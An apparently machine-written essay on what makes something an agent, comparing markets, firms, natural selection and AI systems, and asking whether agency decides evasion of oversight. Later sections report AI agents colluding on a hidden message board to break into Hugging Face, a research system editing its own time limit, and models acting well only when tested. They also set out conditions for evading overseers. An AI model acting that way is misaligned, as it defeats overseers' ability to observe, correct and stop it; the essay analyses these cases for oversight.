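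An ecosystem meets the four criteria even more easily. After a fire, fast-growing plants cover the ground and trees follow from seeds that survived in the soil or blew in. Heavy grazing instead favours thorny and bitter plants. Some people might accept an ecosystem as a borderline case of agency. But a river also meets the criteria, and it is as clear a non-agent as a stone on a slope, because its water just runs downhill. The criteria are therefore too loose to define agency. They can still help to identify systems worth investigating, which may be all Zarncke wanted from them.

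The river can't climb a hill to reach lower ground on the other side, but an exporter will pay to send machinery through Kazakhstan for the profit at the end. The jumping spider in the *Portia* experiments also took a detour when it walked away from its prey in order to reach it. But the exporter planned the route through Kazakhstan, so the detour is evidence that exporters are agents and doesn't settle whether the market is one.

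### Whose adaptation is it?

To decide whether a market is an agent, we have to ask whether the success or failure of the whole market changes what its participants do. One could argue that only the participants adapt, and that "the market reacted" is shorthand for changes such as drivers joining queues and smugglers hiring middlemen. But that argument needs more than the fact that the participants respond to local conditions, because the same is true of the parts of a person. A neuron responds only to the chemicals around it, yet the person walking to the shop for milk is an agent.

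Prices sometimes let a fact about the whole market change what each participant does. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek imagined tin becoming scarcer somewhere in the world. Its price goes up, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know why. If anything in a market resembles steering, this is the best candidate.

A price cap removes this mechanism. Suppose the market's goal is to get petrol to the people who will give up most for it. Under Kenton's definition of an agent, we test this by changing the consequences of the market's present behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If drivers in a state that was already short had become more desperate under the 1974 cap, they couldn't have raised the price, so suppliers would have had no more reason to send tankers there. The drivers would have adapted by getting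 up earlier to queue, but deliveries would have stayed the same and the supposed goal would have gone unmet.

Even without a cap, the same test gives the same result when the consequences fall on outsiders. If a factory's smoke ruins the washing of people who don't buy its products, the price of those products needn't change. It will change if a court makes the factory pay for the damage, because the harm then costs a participant money. So a market responds to consequences only as far as they give some participant a reason to act.

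Price caps, Zarncke's leading example of a market pushing back, are poor evidence that the market itself is an agent. The pushback comes from people pursuing their own ends after the cap has removed the main link between their choices and the overall result. An uncapped market is a better candidate, though to count as an agent it would still need something we could call its goal.

### Does a market have a single goal?

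Economists often model all the buyers in a market as one "representative" consumer with a single utility function. This can fail even with two sensible buyers and two goods. Suppose each buyer has 12 coins a day. The first buys up to 6 bottles of milk and spends anything left on bread. The second buys up to 6 loaves of bread and spends anything left on milk. On Monday bread costs 1 coin and milk costs 2, and on Tuesday bread costs 2 and milk costs 1.

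| | First buyer | Second buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 bread, 6 milk | 6 bread, 3 milk | 6 bread, 9 milk |
| Tuesday | 3 bread, 6 milk | 6 bread, 0 milk | 9 bread, 6 milk |

Suppose one person with 24 coins had made the purchases in the last column. On Monday, Tuesday's basket would have cost 9 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 21 coins. The person could afford it with 3 coins to spare but chose the other basket, so they must prefer 6 bread and 9 milk. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would also have cost 21 coins, and the person again chose the more expensive basket, so they must prefer 9 bread and 6 milk. No consistent set of preferences allows both choices, although each buyer's own choices are consistent.

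Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu proved in the early 1970s how far this problem extends. Let z(p) be the excess demand at a list of prices p, meaning the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount that others want to sell. If everyone is rational, z has two properties:

z(λp) = z(p) for any λ > 0

p · z(p) = 0

When consumers are rational, a market's excess demand (demand minus supply at given prices) has two properties. Doubling every price, including wages, doesn't change it, and the things people want to buy are worth as much in total as the things they want to sell. By the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, rationality implies almost nothing else about excess demand. As long as prices stay away from zero, any continuous function with these two properties is the excess demand of some economy of rational consumers, with no more consumers than goods. Prices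 in such an economy may have several resting points, or none that they reliably return to. In 1960, Herbert Scarf had already described an economy in which prices circle the market-clearing level forever, so we can't assume that every market tends toward balance.

Alan Kirman argued in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) that even when one imaginary consumer fits a market's past choices, that consumer may respond to a new policy differently from the real ones. The imaginary consumer may also prefer one situation to another when every real consumer has the opposite preference. In that case, it would be odd to say that the market was pursuing the imaginary consumer's goal.

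The theorem shows what is possible, but demand in real markets may be more regular. If all buyers would spend an extra coin in the same way, whatever their income, their total demand behaves like one person's. The two buyers above don't meet this condition, since the first would spend the coin on bread and the second on milk. Werner Hildenbrand argued in *Market Demand* (1994) that the variety among households can make total demand fall reliably when prices rise. That would make sales easier to predict, but it wouldn't show that a market has a goal, since water reliably runs downhill without having one.

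Another objection, from welfare economics, is that the market's goal is to maximize a weighted sum of the participants' utilities. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, a competitive market in equilibrium does maximize such a sum. But the weights depend on how well off each participant is at the current prices, so the sum generally changes when prices do. It therefore doesn't provide a standard that the market could fall short of.

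The lack of a utility function doesn't make a market easy to exploit. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues this in *Why Subagents?* (2019) with the example of a committee whose members each have their own utility function and can each veto a trade. No series of trades can leave every member worse off, as the circular fruit swaps left Ann, because someone would veto the trade that hurt them. Yet the committee may refuse to swap A for B or B for A, even when a small bonus comes with the swap, so no single utility function describes its choices. Wentworth treats markets as the standard real example of such a system.

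The two buyers behave this way. If a trader offered them 3 loaves for 3 bottles of milk after Monday's shopping, they would refuse, because the first buyer won't go below 6 bottles and the second already has enough bread and wants the milk. After Tuesday's shopping, they would refuse the opposite swap for similar reasons. Their combined purchases looked circular, but nobody can take their money by offering them a cycle of trades, because they keep whichever basket they start with.

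In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell later identified a weakness in this argument: the members could gain by making agreements in advance. Suppose one possible trade would hurt the first member a little and help the second a lot, and another equally likely trade would do the reverse. Both members expect to gain from promising to accept whichever comes up. A committee that made every such promise would maximize a single weighted sum, and this time the weights would stay fixed. A small partnership might come close to doing this. The buyers and sellers of petrol can't, because most of them never meet and the membership changes daily. So the fact that a market is hard to exploit is no evidence that it has a goal of its own.

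### Firms and natural selection

A firm also consists of people with different aims, so we need a reason to treat it differently from a market. Christian List and Philip Pettit give one in *Group Agency* (2011). In their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how things should be, and a capacity to act when the two don't match. A group can have all of these if it has some way of forming judgments and keeping them consistent.

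Majority voting can't guarantee that a group's judgments are consistent. Suppose three directors have agreed to open a new shop if demand is rising and they can find staff. The first director thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks only that demand is rising, and the third thinks only that they can find staff. A majority accepts each condition, but only the first director thinks the shop should open. If the firm voted on all three questions, it would accept both conditions but reject opening the shop. It can avoid this contradiction by voting only on the conditions, but then it will open a shop that two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent's judgment on a question can differ from what most of its members think.

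A market never has to resolve such a conflict. If two traders disagree about whether the price of oil will rise, one can buy oil from the other, and each acts on their own opinion. The resulting price may carry information about the supply of oil, so a market arguably has something like List and Pettit's first kind of state, but nothing in the market represents how things should be.

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, illustrates the firm's independence with Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. If Apple and Jobs had been the same agent, Apple couldn't have fired him. Kuipers answers the objection that this was only a power struggle among managers by saying that such a struggle can also be how a firm makes a decision. That reply isn't enough by itself, since someone could say that haggling is how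 a market makes decisions. It works for firms because, as Kuipers describes, their members check proposals against the firm's goals and priorities before acting. Kuipers also accepts that a tiny company may be indistinguishable from the people who created it, so the argument applies to large firms.

Natural selection is closer to the market. It has no members who plan, but it can still counteract an intervention. When doctors use an antibiotic widely, bacteria that can break down the drug, pump it out or do without its target become more common. Zarncke compares the market to natural selection because ways of trading that suit the conditions survive and others disappear.

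In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent with a goal and treating selection itself as one, called Mother Nature. Biologists may do either. Okasha defends the first when the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits work together toward one overall goal. A bacterium's sensors and flagella mostly work together in this way. Okasha is much more doubtful about Mother Nature, partly because selection doesn't always raise the average fitness of a population. For example, taller trees get more light by shading their neighbours, so selection can favour height until every tree is putting energy into a trunk and none gets more light than before.

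This resembles Kirman's argument about the market. In both cases each unit's success depends on what the others do, and the combined result needn't be best by any fixed standard. The market also lacks a single purpose, because its sellers want high prices and its buyers want low ones. A firm's employees and managers may disagree just as strongly about wages, but its accounts, plans and board keep it to a policy.

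### Verdicts on the market

The table applies the earlier definitions to the whole market in a good such as petrol, leaving out its participants as separate candidates.

| Definition | Market | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Better outcome than without it | Yes | People gain from trade |
| Optimizing system | Depends on the target | Free prices often return to the market-clearing level, but a capped market doesn't send petrol where people value it most |
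| Maximizes some utility function | Yes | Everything does, if the function can refer to whole histories |
| Has a Markov blanket | Not without a lot of leakage | The same people trade in other markets, and drivers cross borders |
| Maintains itself | Doubtful | Profits attract new traders, but the market has no standard of its own to fall short of |
| Acts on intentions | No | Only participants have them |
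| Deliberates with a world-model | No | Nothing compares options for the market as a whole |
| Has all five elements | No | The market has no commitments |
| Performs optimally | No | Smoke and shortages go uncorrected |
| Goals predict better than rules | Usually not | Supply and demand is a short rule that predicts as well |
| MEG above zero | Yes, with free prices | Goods move toward higher bids, as a stone moves toward low ground |
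| Changes policy when consequences change | No | Participants change theirs when they have a reason to |

The market passes only tests that a stone can also pass, apart from the doubtful case of self-maintenance. The best-supported verdict is that it isn't an agent. This verdict assumes a frame that includes all the buyers and sellers of a good and tracks prices, quantities and waiting times. Within that frame, we test the market with caps, bans and changes in supply, and require its goal to stay the same throughout. If we let the goal change along with prices, a market can count as an agent, but so can nearly anything that reaches a stable state.

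For a narrower purpose, we could reasonably treat the buyers in a market as a single agent. Someone forecasting bread sales after a small price change, in a town where people have similar tastes, may predict well by imagining one large customer. The forecast will become unreliable if the town caps the price, because each person in the queue can separately decide to bribe the baker.

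## Are language models, and groups of them, agents?

The buyers and sellers in a market are agents whether or not the market is one. With a group of AI systems, we also have to ask whether the members are agents. People use "language model" for at least three kinds of system: a model trained only to predict text, a chat assistant made from such a model, and an assistant that can also run programs, browse the web and keep notes. The question should get different answers for these three, and many such systems working together are a fourth case.

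### A model that only predicts text

Developers first train a neural network on a huge collection of writing. The result is a base model, which takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Levine explains the training in terms of surprise. If s(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, its surprise at that text is −log s(x). Training reduces the average surprise over human writing:

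E[−log s(x)] = KL(r‖s) + H(r)

Here r is the true distribution of human writing, KL(r‖s) measures how far the model's probabilities s are from r, and H(r) is the unpredictability of the writing, which no model can reduce.

Predicting text doesn't show that a base model has the goal of predicting it. MacDermott and colleagues proved that nothing is goal-directed toward what it can't affect, and predicting the next word of a letter doesn't change what the letter's author wrote. The model does affect how accurate its predictions are, but a thermometer also affects how accurate its readings are, and accurate readings don't make it an agent.

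A base model can also write if a program repeatedly picks a token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. If the text begins as a detective story, the model will write about someone looking for a murderer, and if it begins as a weather report, the model will write about rain. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that the model by itself is only a model of the world, and that it can simulate agents once something connects it to the world. The base model can imitate an agent such as the detective, whose goal helps us predict the next page, but it is not an agent itself, because a different opening would have produced a different goal or none.

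### Learning within a conversation

Developers make a chat assistant by training a base model further to follow instructions and satisfy people's preferences. The assistant's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds, then usually stay fixed while people use it. A frozen policy generally fails Kenton and colleagues' test. But people pass it partly because we can tell them what has changed, which we can also do with a chat assistant.

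Suppose an assistant is helping someone get a refund and suggests emailing the shop. The user replies that the shop ignores emails and answers only letters, so the assistant drafts a letter. Let π(a | h) be the probability that the assistant gives answer a after a conversation h. The weights fix π for every possible conversation. But once a particular conversation h has taken place, the assistant follows a narrower rule:

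π_h(a | x) = π(a | h, x)

where x is whatever the user writes next. The news about the shop changes π_h but not π, so whether the assistant has changed its policy depends on which of the two we call its policy.

If we hold the assistant to the same standard as a person, it passes the test for adaptation for as long as the conversation lasts. Its rule π is fixed, but we could also describe a person by one fixed rule that takes everything that has happened to them as its input, and nobody would conclude that people never adapt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* calls the assistant's kind of adaptation contextual. It distinguishes this from parametric adaptation, in which a system updates its own rule, and from the reflective adaptation of people, who can also reconsider how they learn.

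An assistant without lasting memory only narrowly passes the test, because it will suggest an email again to the next user, whereas a human adviser would remember the letter.

Definitions that require self-maintenance lead to a different answer. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros concluded in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) that current language models are not agents. A bacterium keeps itself alive by finding food, but an assistant doesn't keep itself running by giving good advice, even though a company may withdraw it for giving bad advice. This difference between assistants and organisms is real, but it doesn't help the person seeking a refund predict what the assistant will suggest next.

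### Is a thermostat more of an agent?

*Goal-Directed Agency*, an entry in the online reference work You On AI Field Guide, credits the psychologist Michael Tomasello with the view that a thermostat has goal-directed agency and a language model does not. A thermostat keeps checking the room's temperature and correcting it. A language model answers a prompt and stops, and a person has to find out whether the answer worked. On this view, agency depends on having a feedback loop like the thermostat's, however simple the system is.

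This account of Tomasello's view is second-hand, and his own abstracts are more cautious. The abstract of *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) mentions neither thermostats nor language models. It suggests that researchers who want more human-like AI could learn from evolution, which gave humans' ancestors a series of increasingly complex "agentive architectures". The abstract of *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, but these organisms also make informed decisions about how best to pursue a goal in the current situation and monitor whether their behaviour is working. A thermostat has only one way to warm a room, so it has nothing to decide and, by this description, has at most part of what makes an organism an agent.

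*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* reverses this order, ranking the language model above the thermostat. It excludes the thermostat because the device has no model of its actions' effects and can't adapt if those effects change. It gives the language model some credit for using the conversation so far and adapting to it. The rankings differ because the first is based on having a feedback loop and the second on flexibility. A chat assistant is flexible but depends on its user to complete the loop, as when the user reported that the shop ignored emails.

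Giving the model tools removes the conflict. An assistant repairing a program can run it, read the error message, change the code and run it again. You On AI Field Guide accepts that future AI systems might have goal-directed agency if they could perceive and act in virtual environments. Such systems are already in common use. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, rates a model by how long the tasks it completes half the time would take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports figures of up to 27 hours for the best public models on software tasks. A system could hardly finish such a task without keeping track of what it had done and recovering from its mistakes.

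Levine thinks the objection that the goal belongs to the user is right for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents, because when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the final goals, while the system forms its own sub-goals and plans. Many employees work this way too, and we still consider them agents.

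Models increasingly choose goals as well. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans’ in an Open-Ended Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a learning task in which they could set their own goals. The models' choices differed substantially from people's. So even if a model is an agent, we can't reliably predict its goals by asking what a person would choose.

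### Willingness and ability

When a model does badly, it may be unable to do the task, or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its own abilities. Let R_π be the score of the model's policy π on a task, R₀ the score from acting at random, and R_c the score of the best policy available to a system with the model's capabilities. Its goal-directedness is

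GD = (E[R_π] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀])

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. In one task the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing among up to five blocks that are each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. Picking two at random gives 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model can measure well enough to average 17 centimetres but averages only 16.5. Then

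GD = (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75

A clumsier model that averages 16 centimetres, and could do no better, scores 1.

To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. They asked the models to estimate the height of a single block, allowing any number of noisy measurements, and recorded the errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

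In a second task, the models were given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In a third, they also had to build the towers. On average, one in five of their actions went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. A fourth task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the tasks in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task.

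Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were over 10 centimetres, taller than any block in the test.

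GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build specified towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so their scores were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

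The researchers also changed the instructions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The second result resembles a check in Kenton's method, where an agent should stop adjusting its behaviour once its choices make no difference to the outcome. But it is only weak evidence that the model cared about the outcome, because the instruction also included the words "why bother", which encouraged the model to do less.

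Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. A model with a low score may still have goals. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be serving that goal instead. The score also can't be used to decide whether something is an agent. A stone has only one option, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero and the score is undefined.

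A related problem is that a model may make a bad move because it is mistaken about where things are. Arghal and colleagues studied this in 2026 by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cross grids with walls. They trained a second network to reconstruct the model's map of each grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They attribute these moves to false beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

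That figure probably overstates the case. The model has only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so even a map with random errors would make many wrong moves look right. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid (about 87 percent) better than the reconstructed one (82.5 percent).

The same experiments showed that other associations can interfere with a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached its destination in all 100 trials. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of trials, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. The goal in the prompt explained most of the model's behavior, but someone who knew only that goal would not have predicted these detours.

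### Where was the agent in the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. According to Levine, the goal of hacking the site came from another AI agent, not from a human. These accounts are consistent if one agent proposed the break-in and others joined to learn about the scoring.

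The individual running agents have the strongest claim to be agents, because each could read the messages, work out what to do and do it. Levine adds that the investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to carry out the attack. Such transcripts are better evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, though a model's written reasoning may not show what actually caused its behaviour.

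The attackers' goal may not count as their own if another agent supplied it. A thermostat's target changes every time someone turns the dial, but about 500 of the agents that communicated on the message board didn't join the attack. Some of them may never have seen the proposal. If many did see it and ignored it, however, then the goal of those that joined was not simply set the way a thermostat's target is.

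If the agents all ran on one model, we can't use its weights alone to explain why some joined and others didn't. We also need to know what each had read and done. The weights also steer nothing until somebody runs them. These are reasons against treating the model as the agent and the running agents as parts of it. Zarncke's program for finding agents would merge units that always responded in exactly the same way, as it merged the solar panels, but these agents responded differently. The model is the right thing to study if we want to predict how new copies would behave in the same situation.

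The group is the hardest candidate. In the philosophical debate Fourie reviews, Peter French argued that a corporation is an agent because its organization chart and rules turn individuals' acts into corporate decisions. Virginia Held argued that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible, unlike a random collection of people. A message board spreads proposals but doesn't provide a way to choose between them. If each agent decided for itself whether to join the attack, the attackers were more like a crowd than a corporation.

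Unlike the buyers and sellers in a market, however, the 700 attackers shared an aim. On Michael Bratman's account of shared agency, people act together when their individual plans fit together in the right way, and no group mind is needed. Neighbours who push a car out of the snow are doing something together, but they haven't become a new agent. This seems the best description of the attackers too, unless they also had some way of settling disagreements and holding one another to a plan.

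Another event somewhat strengthens the case that the group was an agent. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to get into the company's own research computers, so progress could pass from one agent to another. Researchers could test for a group agent by rerunning the evaluation on a closed network and removing the agent that first proposed the goal. They could also give some members information that contradicted what the others had, and see whether the group settled on one view and acted on it. A group agent should have some way of resolving the conflict, whereas a crowd would probably split.

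*Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, contests the common assumption in AI research that agency is purely a property of an individual system. The incident gives their view some support, since what each agent did depended on what others had written. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* similarly argues that developers underestimate risks when they study models one at a time. Both points can be right even if the group was never an agent, because a crowd can also do things none of its members would do alone.

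### The dispute over the word

Computer scientists have used "agent" since at least 1973, and in 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that it might become a "noise term". Brinnae Bent argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that language models have made the problem worse. At one recent conference, for example, one paper used the word for language models connected to make medical decisions, and another used it for programs that learned to play hide and seek. Bent worries that researchers can't compare results, and that lawmakers may adopt an incomplete or outdated definition.

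Bent requires an agent to plan, to have a lasting memory, and to have a measurable and persistent effect on its environment. Simple chatbots don't qualify, and language models with tools are an "edge case" that depends on how developers build them. Two systems with similar designs can therefore get different verdicts. This is sensible, because adding tools and a memory to a chat assistant, without changing its weights, can turn it into a system that pursues a task for hours.

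The leading companies still define "agent" differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, contrast OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that calls a language model at each step could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. The Hugging Face attackers easily fit Anthropic's definition, but they fit OpenAI's only in their assigned work, because they weren't attacking the site on any user's behalf.

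The confusion affects users too. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an AI agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how much it might do in response.

Their remedy is a public compendium that sorts existing tests under five headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence, which means staying consistent over time. One test of navigation gives each attempt a score of

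S · ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path taken. A robot that takes 20 metres to reach a goal 10 metres away scores 0.5, and one that never arrives scores 0, however persistently it searched. Another index deducts half a point when a system ignores a better tool, whether it didn't know about the tool or didn't bother to use it.

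These tests make it easier to compare systems, but they mostly measure success, which Everitt and colleagues tried to separate from goal-directedness. A buyer could use a shared set of scores to see which system is better at a job, but the scores wouldn't show whether a low-scoring system is a weak agent or not an agent at all.

### Verdicts on AI systems

The last column asks about the group itself, apart from its members.

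| Test | Text predictor | Chat assistant | Model with tools and memory | Many copies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains itself | No | No | No | No |
| Deliberates with a world-model | No, though it can write about someone who does | Yes, within a conversation | Yes | Only if they combine their judgments |
| Goals predict better than rules | Only for a character it is writing | Usually | Yes | Yes, while they share an aim |
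| Changes behaviour when consequences change | No | Yes, if someone reports the change | Yes, and it can discover the change itself | Unclear, since the members may each respond separately |
| Meets Bent's three requirements | No | Usually not | Yes, if its memory lasts between tasks | Only if the group has a plan and memory of its own |

For someone who wants to predict what a system will do when its first attempt fails, the model with tools and memory is an agent. The chat assistant is a borderline case, because it can change its plan but usually needs a person to carry the plan out and report what happened.

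## Does being an agent decide whether a system could evade oversight?

Being an agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for evading oversight, although Zarncke warned that an agent might try to outsmart us. Oversight is people's ability to observe, correct and stop a system. A system evades oversight if it keeps producing an outcome after its overseers act to prevent it, whether or not anything intends this. A language model with tools and memory will often find another way to finish a task when its first attempt fails, but it may not be able to get past people who are trying to stop it.

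### Four combinations

| | Could evade its overseers | Could not evade them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A firm that moves its profits abroad to avoid a tax | A frozen chess program that its operator can close |
| Not an agent | A bacterial population exposed to an antibiotic; a petrol market under a price cap | A stone; a bottle cap |

The chess program is an agent as far as its opponent is concerned, but it does nothing to stop the operator from closing it in the middle of a winning game. Its only input is the position on the board, which contains no information about the operator.

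The petrol market isn't an agent, but the drivers who queue are, so one could say that agents are still doing the evading. This isn't true of drug resistance. A resistant bacterium usually survives because it already had a useful mutation, not because it changes what it does to avoid the drug. Its descendants then replace the bacteria that died.

Doctors can take advantage of this. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million resists drug A, one in 100 million resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are independent. An infection of a billion bacteria then contains about ten that will survive drug A and can multiply again. If the patient takes both drugs together, the expected number of survivors is

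10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷

or one in ten million. Tuberculosis patients take several drugs at once for this reason. The treatment works even if doctors publish it in advance, because bacteria can't prepare for a drug they haven't met. A smuggler who reads that customs officers will search two ports can use a third. Knowing whether an evader is an agent therefore helps in choosing a countermeasure, even when evasion is likely either way.

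### What makes evasion possible

A system can evade its overseers only if it responds to what they do, not just to ordinary disturbances. A thermostat compensates for an open window but not for being unplugged.

It also needs another route to the outcome. Suppose overseers block each route with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. A system with one route gets through 10 percent of the time, while a system that can try ten gets through with probability

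1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Memory helps a system avoid retrying routes that have already failed. The memory can be stored outside any individual, as it is in the genes of a bacterial population or on the message board that the Hugging Face attackers used.

A system with a model of its overseers can predict when they will be watching and behave well until they stop watching. No bacterial population can do this, and this ability probably most clearly separates a clever opponent from a process that is merely hard to get rid of.

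Finally, some kinds of evasion require a long plan. If overseers have a 1 percent chance of noticing each step, a plan of 10 steps goes unnoticed 90 percent of the time, a plan of 100 steps 37 percent of the time, and a plan of 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents can recreate some complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks. This shows that they can complete a long task when nobody opposes them, but keeping such a task secret requires a further ability.

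A system with all of these properties would count as an agent under most definitions. But many agents lack several of them, and a market under a price cap has several without being an agent.

Whether a system could evade oversight also depends on its overseers. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* examines how scientists in a computational biology laboratory supervise AI agents and lists four conditions for effective oversight: people must know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a small mistake becomes a serious one. Being able to pause a system is little use to someone who can't tell when to do so. Reliable systems can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people stop paying attention.

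One example is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. We can see what went wrong without deciding whether the AI Scientist was an agent. It had access to the code that set the limit, and moving the limit somewhere it couldn't access would have blocked such edits.

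### Which mistake costs more?

An overseer who isn't sure whether a system is an agent can make two mistakes. Zarncke thinks that overlooking an agent is more dangerous than seeing one that isn't there. A simple calculation shows when this justifies taking precautions. Let p be the probability that the system is an agent, L the loss from missing an agent, and C the cost of a false alarm. The expected costs are

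without precautions: p · L

with precautions: (1 − p) · C

Precautions pay when the first is larger, which means that

p > C / (C + L)

If C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent, so an overseer who thinks the system is very probably not an agent should still take precautions. The threshold is higher if the precautions don't always work. If they prevent only half the loss, and the overseer bears C whether or not they turn out to be needed, they are worth taking only when p is above 1/(0.5 × 50), or 4 percent.

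The calculation assumes that missed agents cause harm and that nothing else does. But what the overseer fears is evasion. If a is the probability that the system evades oversight given that it is an agent, and b the probability that it does so given that it isn't, then

P(evasion) = p · a + (1 − p) · b

and the overseer should compare this number with the threshold. For the bacterial population, b is high, so precautions pay even if p is zero. For the chess program, a is close to zero, so they don't pay even if p is one. The verdict on agency matters only when a and b differ enough to move the total across the threshold.

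A low threshold can also lead to too many alarms. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 systems, of which 10 could cause serious harm by evading oversight. The screening test detects 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, or about 500. Only 9 of the roughly 509 alarms, or 1.8 percent, are real. That is just below the 2 percent threshold for C = 1 and L = 50, so it wouldn't be worth acting on an alarm without further evidence. False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, because inspectors investigating harmless systems aren't investigating dangerous ones.

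Treating too many systems as agents can also lead people to blame the wrong party. Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures that a system's builders or the organisations deploying it did more to cause. Blaming the AI agent can protect those organisations in much the same way.

Companies can also play down what a model did. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI company Anthropic. According to Calvin, the company told Congress that incidents in which its models hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked that statement back. Both explanations can be partly right, because a badly configured test gives a model a route to the outside world and the model's tendencies affect whether it takes that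 route.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence in the Hugging Face incident that AI agents act of their own volition, but adds that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. It is right about the damage, but volition is a higher standard than agency. We can restrict what a program can reach without first settling whether it has either.

### Can we find out by prodding?

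The obvious way to learn whether a system would evade oversight is to block it and watch what it does. Kenton's definition of agency relies on this kind of intervention, but a system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

A system can evade oversight without being an agent. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test, and on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was just following rules designed by engineers, who were the agents in this case.

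We can calculate how much a passed test is worth. Let p now be the probability that a system would evade oversight in real use, and let r be the probability that such a system recognises the test and behaves well. If it always gives itself away otherwise, and harmless systems always pass, then

P(would evade | passed) = p · r / (p · r + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10 percent. If r is one half, passing the test lowers the probability to 5.3 percent. If r is 90 percent, passing the test lowers it only to 9.1 percent, so we learn almost nothing from it.

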